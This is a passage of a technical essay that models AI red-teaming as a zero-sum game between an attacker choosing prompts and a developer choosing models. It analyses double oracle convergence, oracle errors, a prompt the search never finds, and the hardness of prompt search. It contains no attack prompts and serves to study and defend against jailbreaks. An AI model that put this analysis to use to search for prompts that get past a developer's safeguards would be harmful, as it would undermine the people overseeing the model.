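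To prove this, draw *k* models independently from the defender's optimal mixture. For any one prompt, the average loss over these models is an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at most *V*. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average exceeds *V* + ε with probability at most e^(−2*k*ε²), which is below 1/|*A*| when *k* is larger than ln|*A*|/(2ε²). Summed over all |*A*| prompts, the expected number whose average loss exceeds *V* + ε is then below 1, so at least one possible draw has no such prompts. Choosing uniformly from the models in that draw gives a worst-case loss of at most *V* + ε.

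The attacker's formula, ln|Θ|/(2ε²), depends on the number of models in Θ, while the defender's doesn't. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion settings. For ε = 0.1, the formula then gives about 3.9 trillion prompts. This is an upper limit and can be far too high. In string guessing with 20 bits, the formula gives 694 strings for the attacker, when 10 are enough.

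A similar result holds when the game is not strictly zero-sum, which can happen when the defender is also rewarded for finishing its task. According to *Small Support Equilibria in Large Games* (2013), Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which the size of the mixtures grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices.

Lipton and Young's proof shows that a good list of models exists, but it draws that list from the optimal mixture, which the developer doesn't have. In the bigger-number game, for example, the optimal mixture contains one model, but the loop can take a million rounds to find it.

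### Finding them can take √N steps

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved a limit on how much a cleverer algorithm could gain using the same oracles. They consider games with *N* choices for each player, in which the algorithm can look up the loss for any pair of choices and ask for a best response to any mixture of choices. In the hardest of these games, no algorithm can reliably get within 1/4 of the game value in fewer than about √*N* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit also applies to the double oracle algorithm, because the proof counts the different choices an algorithm uses and each round adds at most two.

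Their hard game takes place on a *d*-dimensional cube with *N* = 2ᵈ corners. Every corner has a height, and every corner except the single peak has a higher neighbour. Each player picks a corner. The loss is 1 if the attacker's corner is higher and 0 otherwise, except that when both players pick the peak it is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. The game value is therefore 1/4 or 3/4, and an algorithm can't tell which without learning about the peak.

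For each request, the oracle returns the highest corner among those in the mixture and their neighbours. This is a correct best response because it beats everything in the mixture, but it reveals only one step uphill. The peak would be an equally good reply, so the result depends on the oracle breaking ties unhelpfully. In 1983 David Aldous studied the problem of climbing such a cube, and Scott Aaronson later showed that it takes about √*N* look-ups in the worst case.

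Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that matches the limit, with a running time of about √*N*/ε². It samples about √*N* choices at random, so that one of them is probably among the best √*N*, and then follows the best responses from there. Without best-response oracles, the time grows with *N* itself. Perfect oracles therefore save a lot of time, but for a game with as many choices as there are 20-token prompts, √*N* is still about 10⁴⁷. The logarithmic factors would remove several zeros, but the running time would still be impractical.

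This limit applies to games with no helpful structure. Hazan and Koren point out that when the losses are linear or convex in the players' choices, algorithms can often finish in time that depends only on log *N*. Nobody has shown that language models' losses have this kind of structure over prompts.

In some games, the loop is slow only because of the mixture it responds to. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study rules that pick this mixture from the restricted game's losses alone, including the standard rule of playing the restricted game's equilibrium. For every such rule, they construct a game with *N* choices in which the loop either never converges or needs at least *N* − 1 rounds. For some of these games, a different rule finishes within *S* + 2 rounds, where *S* is the number of choices in the equilibrium mixture.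 With 100 choices and an equilibrium that uses 3 of them, the loop would take at most 5 rounds instead of at least 99.

The faster rule needs losses from the full game, which a developer doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues instead train replies to several mixtures, estimate how exploitable the list would be with each reply added, and keep the reply with the lowest estimate. This method took fewer rounds in their experiments, but in red-teaming every extra candidate would mean another attack search or training run.

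### Why it is usually faster

These results describe the worst possible games. Zhang and Sandholm write that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in games too large to write out in full. The algorithm took between 14 and 47 rounds on the planning problems of McMahan and colleagues.

One reason is that when one player has few choices, the other player's equilibrium mixture is small too. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) show in *Online Double Oracle* that if a game has a unique equilibrium and one player has only *m* choices, neither player's equilibrium mixture uses more than *m*. If the developer in such a game could choose among only 50 models, the attacker's optimal mixture would contain at most 50 prompts, however large *A* is.

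Dinh and colleagues also tested how many choices an algorithm adds. They generated games with random losses and kept the number of choices for one player fixed. As they gave the other player more choices, the number of choices the algorithm found grew at first, then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the equilibrium mixture. This is encouraging for games with a small equilibrium, but in random symmetric games where both players' numbers of choices grow together, the expected equilibrium mixture uses about half of all the choices.

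The most impressive results come from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, report that related algorithms have beaten human experts and earlier AI systems at large games such as StarCraft. Those wins don't show that the gap is small, and they note that exact convergence is often infeasible in large games. The evidence for fast convergence to an equilibrium is strongest in games small enough to compute exact best responses.

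Starting with good lists can also reduce the number of rounds. *CAP-DO* (2026) uses machine learning to propose starting choices from related games, much as a red team might start with a library of known jailbreaks. The worst-case bound is still the number of choices not yet on the lists, so starting with 10,000 known jailbreaks out of 10⁹⁴ prompts hardly lowers it.

### Learning while the lists grow

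Dinh and colleagues' Online Double Oracle adjusts the mixture a little at every step instead of solving each restricted game completely. It reduces the weight of choices that have recently led to bad results. Each player's oracle responds to the opponent's average play since the player's list last grew. When the oracle finds a new choice, the algorithm adds it to the list and restarts with equal weights.

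Their guarantee concerns regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. After *T* steps, the average regret is at most

√(*k* ln *k* / (2*T*)),

where *k* is the length of the player's final list. If both players use the method, the gap between their average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets. With 100 choices on each list, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 92,000 steps. The basic version calls both oracles at every step, so this would be far too expensive for red-teaming if the bound were typical. In tests on two small poker games, the method needed fewer best responses than other double oracle methods to reach a low gap.

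The regret bound helps the defender because it holds against any sequence of attacks, including those from attackers who play badly or change their methods. But the bound depends on *k*, which can be as large as the full set of choices. This still happens in the bigger-number game, because the oracle again moves up one step at a time. Dinh and colleagues describe finding a theoretical limit on *k* as an important problem for future work.

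*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) attributes some of the rounds to the restarts, because each one discards what the player has learned about the older choices. The paper's method gives a new choice the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the beginning. A single calculation against the opponent's average past play gives this weight. Suppose two old choices have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3. The player then uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would give each a probability of 1/3.

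This removes the ln *k* from the rate, leaving a gap on the order of √(*k*/*T*), provided that the total penalty for adding new choices grows no faster than *k*. Wang and colleagues' measurements support that condition but don't prove it in general. Their bound also covers only deviations to choices already on the final lists, so for red-teaming it leaves out the prompts nobody has found yet, which matter most.

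### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can choose each message after reading the model's last reply. A single choice in the game is therefore a complete plan, with a message ready for every reply the model might give. Suppose the attacker sends two messages of 20 tokens, and the model can reply to the first in 1,000 ways. A plan contains one opening and 1,000 follow-ups, so there are |*A*|¹⁰⁰¹ plans, a number with about 94,000 digits. Lipton and Young's formula is proportional to the logarithm of the number of plans, so the number of models it gives grows by a factor of 1,001, to about 10.8 million at ε = 0.1.

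*XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of rounds with an extensive-form double oracle, which works on the tree of moves. Its restricted game stores individual moves at each information state, which is a point where a player must act, together with everything that player has seen and done so far. The players can then combine moves from different plans. If one attack has a good opening and another has a good follow-up to the same exchange, the restricted game already includes the combination, so the oracle doesn't have to find it as a new plan.

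Every round except the last adds a new move at some information state. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of information states, including the ends of conversations, whereas the standard algorithm's bound is the number of complete plans. In the two-message example, the bound falls from a number with 94,000 digits to one with about 200, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee for free text.

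In small games, the extensive-form method can need far fewer rounds than PSRO. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues tested PSRO with exact best responses on a game in which one player picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games and both players then play it. The other player needs a move for each game, so there are 3² = 9 plans. PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 trials. In Leduc poker, a small game researchers often use for testing, PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than the extensive-form method was after 7.

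The paper also describes a version for neural networks, in which a player chooses at each turn which stored policy moves next. A red team could similarly let different attacking models write different messages in the same conversation. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the best responses it finds are good enough, so the bound on the number of rounds no longer applies.

Fewer rounds can also mean more work in each one. The extensive-form method solves its restricted games to a tolerance that it repeatedly halves. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) calculates that the work per stage grows at least fourfold with each halving, or about a millionfold over ten stages. In the worst case, the total number of samples is exponential in the number of information states. The paper proposes calling the oracles at fixed intervals instead, and *Sample-Efficient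 Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives two versions whose sample counts grow only polynomially.

Even polynomial growth in the number of rounds is too much when the information states are all possible conversations. A developer would first have to group messages and replies into a manageable number of types. A bound for the grouped game would apply to real conversations only if all the messages in a group caused nearly the same loss, and a single unusual wording could make that assumption false.

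## What changes when the defender's parameters are continuous

The round counts so far apply only when each player has finitely many choices. A model's parameters are real numbers, so even one parameter gives the defender infinitely many choices, and the bound of |*A*| + |Θ| − 1 rounds becomes infinite. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, which makes Θ finite, but Θ is still far too large for the bound to be useful.

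### The game still has a value

Von Neumann's theorem covers finite games, but infinite games can lack a value. In one such game, each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture one player commits to, the other can name a number high enough to beat it 99% of the time. Whoever commits first can therefore be made to lose almost every time, so there is no value that both players can guarantee.

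This can't happen in red-teaming, because the attacker has finitely many prompts and the loss stays between 0 and 1. To see why, we can treat a model's losses on the |*A*| prompts as the coordinates of a point. In the two-by-two game, θ₁ is the point (0.5, 0) and θ₂ is (0, 1). A mixture of models is a weighted average of such points, so the mixtures fill the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. In the two-by-two game, the hull is the line segment between θ₁ and θ₂.

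Let *V* be the lowest worst-case loss that mixtures of models can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. The attacker can guarantee a loss of at least *V*, for the following reasons.

- No point in the hull has all its coordinates below *V*. Let *B* be the set of all points that do. The hull and *B* are both convex, and they don't overlap.
- A flat surface therefore separates them. This means that there are weights *p*(*a*), not all zero, for which the weighted sum Σ *p*(*a*) *x*(*a*) is at least as large at every point *x* of the hull as at any point of *B*.
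- No weight is negative. The coordinates of points in *B* can be arbitrarily far below zero, and a negative weight would make the sum arbitrarily large there.
- Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a mixed strategy for the attacker. *B* contains points whose coordinates are all just below *V*, so the weighted sum must be at least *V* everywhere in the hull.

The attacker can guarantee *V* and the defender can get as close to it as they like, so *V* is the game value. In the two-by-two game, the segment touches the corner of *B* at (1/3, 1/3), and they are separated by a line whose weights, 2/3 and 1/3, are the attacker's optimal mixture.

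The proof doesn't require the loss to be continuous, but it doesn't show that any defence attains *V*. Suppose there is one prompt, its loss is 1/(1 + *e*^θ), and θ can be any real number. The loss approaches 0 as θ grows but never reaches it, so *V* is 0 and no defence attains it.

This cannot happen if Θ is compact and the loss is continuous in θ. Compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from −10 to 10 with its endpoints. Continuous means that small enough changes to the parameters change the loss as little as desired. The loss points and their hull are then compact too, so some mixture attains *V*. That mixture and the attacker's weights form an equilibrium. Li, Wang and Chen (2025) prove the same result in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* by approximating the continuous side with finite grids.

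Having finitely many prompts also limits the size of the defence, because by Carathéodory's theorem the optimal mixture needs at most |*A*| models. Lipton and Young's formula for a near-optimal defence still applies, since it doesn't depend on the number of models in Θ. When both sides have infinitely many choices, there may be no such limit. Adam and colleagues point to continuous games in which every equilibrium mixes over uncountably many choices.

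### Why sampling keeps the loss continuous

A language model chooses each token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary, converting the scores to probabilities and sampling a token from them. In an ordinary network, the scores are continuous in θ, so the probabilities are too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The loss *u*(*a*, θ) is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its harm score. If answers have a maximum length, this is a finite sum of continuous terms, so the loss is continuous in θ.

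If a model always takes the likeliest token, its behavior can change discontinuously with its parameters. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the score for refusing exceeds the score for complying by θ. With sampling, the model complies with probability 1/(1 + *e*^θ), so moving θ from −0.01 to 0.01 lowers that probability from 0.5025 to 0.4975. If the model always takes the likeliest token, the same change takes it from always complying to never complying.

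Such a jump can leave the defender without a best response. Suppose θ ranges from 0 to 1, and the model complies with a harmful prompt at θ = 0 but refuses it at any higher θ. On a harmless prompt, the defender loses θ for needless caution. Against an equal mixture of the two prompts, the defender's best choice would be the smallest θ above 0, but no such number exists. The game still has a value, but the defender cannot have an exact oracle.

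Many systems sample at a reduced temperature by dividing the scores by a number *T* below 1 before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the loss continuous but makes it steeper. In the refusal example, the slope at θ = 0 is 1/(4*T*), which is 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and 25 at 0.01. Settings that keep only the most likely tokens bring back small jumps in the loss, because a tiny change in θ can move a token across the cutoff.

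### A loop that never finishes

Even with a continuous loss and exact oracles, the defender can keep finding new models forever. For example, suppose θ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily a model answers. Prompt *a*₁ is harmful and causes a loss of θ². Prompt *a*₂ is harmless, and needless refusals cause a loss of 1 − θ. The best defence makes the two losses equal, so θ² = 1 − θ, which gives θ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The game's value is then about 0.382.

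The loop starts with *a*₁ and θ = 0, a model that refuses everything. The first two rounds add *a*₂ and θ = 1. After that, only the defender adds new strategies.

| Round | Models in the mixture | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.3750 | 0.5000 | 0.1250 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.3750 | 0.4000 | 0.0250 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.3819 | 0.3889 | 0.0069 | 0.625 |
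| 6 | 0.5 and 0.625 | 0.3805 | 0.3824 | 0.0018 | 0.5625 |
| 7 | 0.5625 and 0.625 | 0.3817 | 0.3821 | 0.0004 | 0.59375 |

In each of these rounds, the defender mixes the nearest listed models below and above 0.618, and the best response to the attacker's mixture is the model halfway between them. The gap shrinks about fourfold per round but never reaches 0. Every listed θ is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, while the optimal θ is irrational, so the defender always has a better model to add.

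The lists never stop growing, so the first half of the proof for finite games fails. But a developer who accepts a gap of 0.01 can stop in round 5.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Adam and colleagues proved that this loop is typical. Their theorem covers every zero-sum game with compact sets of choices and a continuous loss, provided that both oracles are exact. For finite games, it repeats the result of McMahan and colleagues. For infinite games, it has one part for an approximate equilibrium and one for an exact equilibrium:

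- If the tolerance ε is above 0, the loop stops after finitely many rounds with an ε-equilibrium, in which each player mixes finitely many choices.
- If ε = 0, the loop either stops at an equilibrium or runs forever. If it runs forever, some subsequence of its mixtures converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, which Adam and colleagues list as an open problem. The gap can also rise from one iteration to the next, as it can in finite games.

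The mixtures in the example converge to the single model θ = 0.618 without ever containing it. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) measures this convergence with the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each bit of probability by the distance it has to move to turn one mixture into another, then adds up the results. In the example, the distance to the optimal model falls from 0.5 in round 3 to about 0.0125 in round 7. A measure that only compared how often two mixtures use identical models would show no progress. The paper also extends the theorem to games with more than two players and to games that are not zero-sum.

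The theorem refers to subsequences because several models can be equally good. Adam and colleagues give an example in which one player has two copies of every choice and the oracle alternates between them, so the choices never converge. Neural networks have many such copies, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes θ but not the model's behaviour. A loop could alternate between these copies forever, but this would be harmless because the losses still converge.

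Li and colleagues argue that convergence results for continuous games don't apply when one side's choices are discrete, because the loss is then no longer continuous. This appears to be wrong. A finite set of prompts is compact, and because separate prompts can't get arbitrarily close, a loss that is continuous in θ for each prompt is also continuous in the prompt and θ together. Adam and colleagues' definition of an infinite game also includes games in which only one side has infinitely many choices.

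With finitely many prompts, the loop has to stop. Suppose the gap stayed above ε forever. The attacker would eventually run out of new prompts, and each new model after that would have to beat every listed model by more than ε against the attacker's current mixture. Models with nearly the same parameters have nearly the same losses, so each new model would have to be at least some fixed distance from all the old ones. A bounded set of parameters has room for only finitely many models spaced that far apart.

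### How many rounds fit into the parameter set

This argument also gives a crude limit on the number of rounds. Suppose the loss is *L*-Lipschitz in θ, which means that moving the parameters by a distance *r* changes the loss on any prompt by at most *Lr*. Suppose also that Θ lies inside a ball of radius *R* in *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of parameters. Then at most

|*A*| + (1 + 2*RL*/ε)^*d*

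rounds have a gap above ε.

The first term covers the rounds that add a new prompt. In any other round, the attacker's best response *a*⁺ is already on the list, so the upper bound *U*(*a*⁺, *q*) equals the restricted value *v*. If the gap is above ε, the defender's new model θ⁺ has a loss below *v* − ε against *p*. Every listed model has a loss of at least *v* against *p*, because *p* is optimal in the restricted game. The new model's loss is therefore more than ε below that of every listed model, so it is more than ε/*L* away from all of them.

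We can draw a ball of radius ε/(2*L*) around each model added in such a round. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius *R* + ε/(2*L*). A ball's volume is proportional to the *d*-th power of its radius, so the number of balls is at most the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller, raised to the power of *d*, which is (1 + 2*RL*/ε)^*d*.

In the example with the optimal model at 0.618, *d* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and *L* = 2. For ε = 0.01, the formula allows up to 203 rounds with a gap above 0.01, but the loop had only four.

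The formula is useless for a language model. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 somewhere in Θ, then 2*RL* is at least 1. Even if it is exactly 1, with ε = 0.1, the second term is 11^*d*, which has about 7.3 billion digits for a model with 7 billion parameters. The 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens add practically nothing to it. Under the same assumptions, the second term would be only 1,331 for a defence with three adjustable settings, such as the thresholds of three filters. The formula also overcounts, because it treats models with different parameters as different even when they behave identically.

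Some of Adam and colleagues' experiments suggest that the steepness of the loss matters more than the number of dimensions. They tested a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their armies among several battlefields. A parameter *c* sets the advantage a player needs to win a battlefield outright, and the payoff has a slope of 1/*c*. Convergence appeared to depend more on *c* than on whether there were 3 or 10 battlefields. It was also much faster when the starting lists contained the three ways of sending a whole army to one battlefield than when they contained a random point. But a defender with 7 billion parameters has far more than 10 dimensions. Kroupa and Votroubek, as quoted in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024), expect fast convergence when the dimensions are small and the restricted games are not large.

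### Solving the whole defence again each round

A developer can avoid the dependence on *d* by keeping a list of prompts but no list of models. In each round, the developer finds the best defence in all of Θ against the listed prompts, and the attacker's oracle then finds the worst prompt against that defence. The developer adds this prompt to the list, or stops if it is already there.

This loop takes at most |*A*| rounds, because every round except the last adds a prompt. It also stops at an optimal defence. The lowest worst-case loss that any defence can achieve against the listed prompts is no higher than the lowest achievable against all of *A*, because every listed prompt is in *A*. The loop stops when the worst prompt in *A* for the current defence is already on the list. The current defence then has the same worst-case loss against all of *A* as against the list, so no other defence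 can do better.

In the example above, the best defence against *a*₁ alone is θ = 0, and the attacker responds with *a*₂. The best defence against both is θ = 0.618, and the worst prompt against it is already on the list. The loop therefore takes two rounds to find the model that the double oracle algorithm approaches but never reaches.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, study this approach for engineering designs with uncertain conditions. They prove that it converges when the design problem is convex and the worst-case search is exact, even if the set of possible conditions is infinite. In their simulations it typically took about ten rounds. Starting each optimization from the previous solution kept the total computation, excluding the worst-case searches, to three or four times what was needed when ignoring the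 uncertainty. They note that with an approximate search, one can't even be sure whether a given design is robust.

However, each round is harder for the defender. In the double oracle algorithm, the defender minimizes an average of the losses with fixed weights, as in ordinary training. Here, the defender has to minimize the largest loss on the list. The defender may also have to optimize several models and their probabilities at once to reach the game value, because a mixture can have a lower worst-case loss than any single model. The limit of |*A*| rounds holds only if the defender finds the global optimum each time. If training misses a better defence, the loop can stop before reaching the lowest possible worst-case loss.

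### Gradient descent as the defender's oracle

All these results assume, as Kroupa and Votroubek state, that each player can find a globally optimal best response. In red-teaming, the defender's oracle is a training run. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes θ by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, so a point that no small step improves may not be a global minimum. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that, for smooth functions in general, no method can efficiently find a point whose loss is close to the global minimum. They note that gradient descent can still find an approximately stationary point, where no small step helps much, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

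A stationary point can be far from a best response. In the earlier example with losses 1 − (1 − θ)² and 1 − θ², if the attacker sends *a*₁ with probability 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 at θ = 0, rises to a peak of 0.76 at θ = 0.6, and falls to 0.6 at θ = 1. Gradient descent that starts at θ = 0.7 moves to θ = 1 and stops there, although the loss is lower at θ = 0. Safety training usually starts from the current model, so the result of one round can depend on where the last one ended.

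The developer can tell that training has worked when the model's loss is close to 0, its lowest possible value. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies the double oracle method to a game with one exact oracle, which checks a finite library of attack policies, and one learned oracle, which uses reinforcement learning to choose what the agents can see. The paper claims only an "empirical equilibrium", because the learned oracle has no proven error limit. But the payoff can't fall below 0, so whenever the learned oracle reaches 0, its response must be optimal. Likewise, if a language model's loss after training is 0.02, no other model can beat it by more than 0.02. This check becomes less useful as the attacker's mixture improves. Near equilibrium, even the best model has a loss close to the game value, so if that value is 0.3, the check can't show whether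 a loss of 0.3 is the best possible or 0.3 too high.

### Training both players at once

A developer could instead update both players together, with each step by the defender aiming to lower the loss and each step by the attacker aiming to raise it. The attacker's choice must then also be continuous, such as a small change to the model's internal representation of a prompt.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that finding a stable pair of choices for two players is much harder than training one player. Suppose the defender picks *x* and the attacker picks *y*, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (*x* − *y*)². The attacker wants to be far from *x* and the defender wants to be close to *y*, so no pair of single choices is stable. The paper proves that even deciding whether such a game has an approximately stable pair is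 NP-hard in general. Mixed strategies solve this example. If the attacker picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the defender picks 1/2, neither can gain by deviating, and the value of the game is 1/4.

Settling for a pair that neither player can improve much with a small step doesn't make the problem easy. Such a pair always exists when the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. They include finding a Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum.

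Their proof relies on constraints that make the attacker's allowed choices depend on the defender's. In red-teaming, the two usually choose independently. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard in that case. They attribute the difference from ordinary training to the lack of a potential function, a quantity that improves with every step. The loss is such a quantity when only the defender trains, but none exists when both players train, and the process tends to cycle. Bernasconi and colleagues then proved that any method that learns about the game only by looking up losses and gradients needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

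These hardness results don't directly apply to red-teaming with a finite list of prompts. The expected loss *U*(*p*, θ) is linear in the attacker's probabilities, and Bernasconi and colleagues note that algorithms can find local solutions of such problems in polynomial time. In a local solution, the attacker's mixture is close to a best response, but the defender's model is only locally good: small changes to its parameters can't improve it much, though larger changes might. The running time grows with the number of variables, including one probability per prompt, so this approach is feasible for a list of 30 prompts but not for 10⁹⁴.

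### A guarantee when the defender's problem is convex

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) proves convergence for a continuous defender under conditions that a training run doesn't meet. The defender is a ranger who divides a budget of patrol hours among the regions of a park. The opponent picks a probability distribution over where poachers set snares, and this distribution must stay close to one that a generative model learned from past data.

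The ranger's payoff is concave in the patrol hours, meaning each extra hour helps less than the one before. A standard solver can therefore find the exact best patrol. The opponent's best response also has an exact formula, which shifts probability towards the snare placements that are worst for the ranger. Both sets of choices are compact. The main error comes from estimating payoffs from random samples.

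The theorem controls this error by increasing the sample size. In round *i*, the program draws about

*CM*²(*i* + 1)² *i*^(1+δ) / ε²

samples from each of the opponent's listed distributions, where *M* is the highest possible payoff, *C* is a constant and δ is any positive number. The loop then stops after finitely many rounds and, with at least a chosen probability, returns a 4ε-equilibrium. By round 30, each distribution needs more than 7,000 times as many samples as in round 1.

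One step of the proof is weak because it bounds the chance of a bad estimate in a fixed round, but the loop itself determines when it stops. Adding up the chances over all possible stopping rounds would fix this, for example with δ = 1, but would require even larger samples.

All the experiments used 500 samples and 30 rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover them. On synthetic data and on records from a national park in Uganda, the double oracle method's average shortfall from the best possible patrol was still 62% to 74% smaller than that of plans made by assuming the learned distribution was correct. It also did better than a method that kept no lists and alternated between improving the patrol and finding the worst distribution, which resembles attack-and-patch training.

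For red-teaming, the corresponding condition is that the loss is convex in θ. The defender would then not need a mixture, because a single model with the mixture's average parameters would do at least as well against every prompt. The loss isn't convex when a developer trains a whole language model. It could be made convex by leaving the language model fixed and training only a linear filter on its internal activations, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy. The guarantee would then apply to the filter's training loss rather than to harm, and the best linear filter might still let many attacks through. The guarantee would also require an attacker's oracle that can find the worst prompt.

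## Searching for the worst prompt with an imperfect attack oracle

No known oracle is certain to find the worst prompt for a large language model. Developers instead use heuristic searches, which try many prompts, keep the most harmful one, and stop when their budget runs out. The defender's oracle, a training run, can also fail to find the best defense. But the two errors have very different consequences for what a developer can claim when the loop stops.

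### What oracle errors do to the two bounds

Suppose the defender currently plays the mixture *q* and the attacker plays *p*. The attack search returns a prompt *â* whose loss against *q* is within ε_A of the highest possible. Training returns a model θ̂ whose loss against *p* is within ε_D of the lowest possible. Then

*U*(*â*, *q*) ≤ max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *q*) ≤ *U*(*â*, *q*) + ε_A

*U*(*p*, θ̂) − ε_D ≤ min over θ of *U*(*p*, θ) ≤ *U*(*p*, θ̂).

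The middle terms are the true upper and lower bounds on the game value. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap ≤ true gap ≤ measured gap + ε_A + ε_D.

Apart from sampling noise, the left-hand inequality always holds. Every loss found by the search comes from a real prompt, so the search can understate the upper bound but not overstate it. Similarly, imperfect training can only overstate the lower bound. Both errors make the gap look smaller than it is. A large measured gap therefore proves that the loop has not reached an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the oracles are weak.

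The first line also gives the safety claim that the defender's worst case is at most the measured worst case plus ε_A. If the highest loss the search finds is 0.12 and ε_A is 0.05, no prompt causes a loss above 0.17. Without a bound on ε_A, the developer knows only that the worst case is between 0.12 and 1.

The training error ε_D does not appear in that line. Poor training can therefore leave the developer with a weaker defence than it could have had, but only a poor attack search can make the safety claim false.

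### Oracles with a known error

Dinh and colleagues prove that the double oracle algorithm still reaches an ε-equilibrium in a finite game if each oracle's response is within ε of the best. The proof closely follows the one for exact oracles. The lists can't grow forever, so eventually both oracles return choices that are already listed. The returned prompt is listed, so it causes a loss of at most the restricted value *v* against *q*. It is also within ε of the best prompt, so no prompt in *A* can cause a loss above *v* + ε against *q*. By the same argument, no model has a loss below *v* − ε against *p*. Neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, but the gap, which is the sum of both gains, can be as large as 2ε.

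The errors don't build up over the rounds, because the proof uses only the oracles' last responses. Dinh and colleagues prove a similar result for their online method, where the errors raise the bound on long-run average regret from 0 to ε.

Dinh and colleagues see these results as a justification for using reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses in large games. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that its answer is within a known ε of the best response. When losses run from 0 to 1, any oracle is within 1 of the best response, and for ε = 1 the lemma guarantees nothing. In their poker experiments, they imitated the approximate oracles of PSRO by adding random noise to exact best responses. Such noise is a milder error than a blind spot, which can make a search miss the same prompt in every round.

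### A prompt the search never finds

In the two-prompt example, the loop stopped at an equal mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. Suppose there is also a third prompt with loss

*u*(*a*₃, θ) = 0.9|2θ − 1|.

This prompt causes a loss of 0.9 at θ = 0 and at θ = 1, but 0 at θ = 0.5. If the attack search never finds it, the loop runs as before, stopping in round 3 and reporting a worst case of 0.5 and a gap of 0. The mixture's true worst case is 0.9, because *a*₃ causes that loss against both of its models.

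With an exact search, the attacker would find *a*₃ in round 3 and the loop would continue.

| Round | Prompts | Models | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a*₁, *a*₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | *a*₃ |
| 4 | *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | θ = 0.5 |
| 5 | *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.587 | nothing |

The optimal defence uses θ = 0.5 with probability 8/23, or about 0.35, and splits the remaining probability equally between θ = 0 and θ = 1. The third prompt, *a*₃, then causes an expected loss of 0.9 × 15/23, or about 0.587. Each of the other two prompts causes the same expected loss, 0.75 × 8/23 + 7.5/23. The attacker's optimal mixture sends *a*₃ with probability 5/23 and each of the others with probability 9/23. Against this mixture, no θ brings the expected loss below about 0.587.

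The missed prompt also leads the developer to choose the wrong defence. On the two known prompts, the mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 1 looks better, with a worst case of 0.5 compared with 0.75 for the single model θ = 0.5. Including *a*₃ raises the mixture's worst case to 0.9 and leaves the single model's at 0.75.

If the attack search is exact but training never finds θ = 0.5, the loop stops in round 4 and correctly reports a worst case of 0.9.

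### Finding the worst prompt is NP-hard

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to search for prompts for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They ask whether some prompt, placed before a given query, makes the model produce a chosen answer with at least a chosen probability. The prompt's length may grow at most polynomially with the answer's length.

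They prove that this problem is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt by running the model. But an efficient method for deciding whether a suitable prompt exists would also lead to efficient methods for every other problem in NP, including many for which researchers have found none after decades of work.

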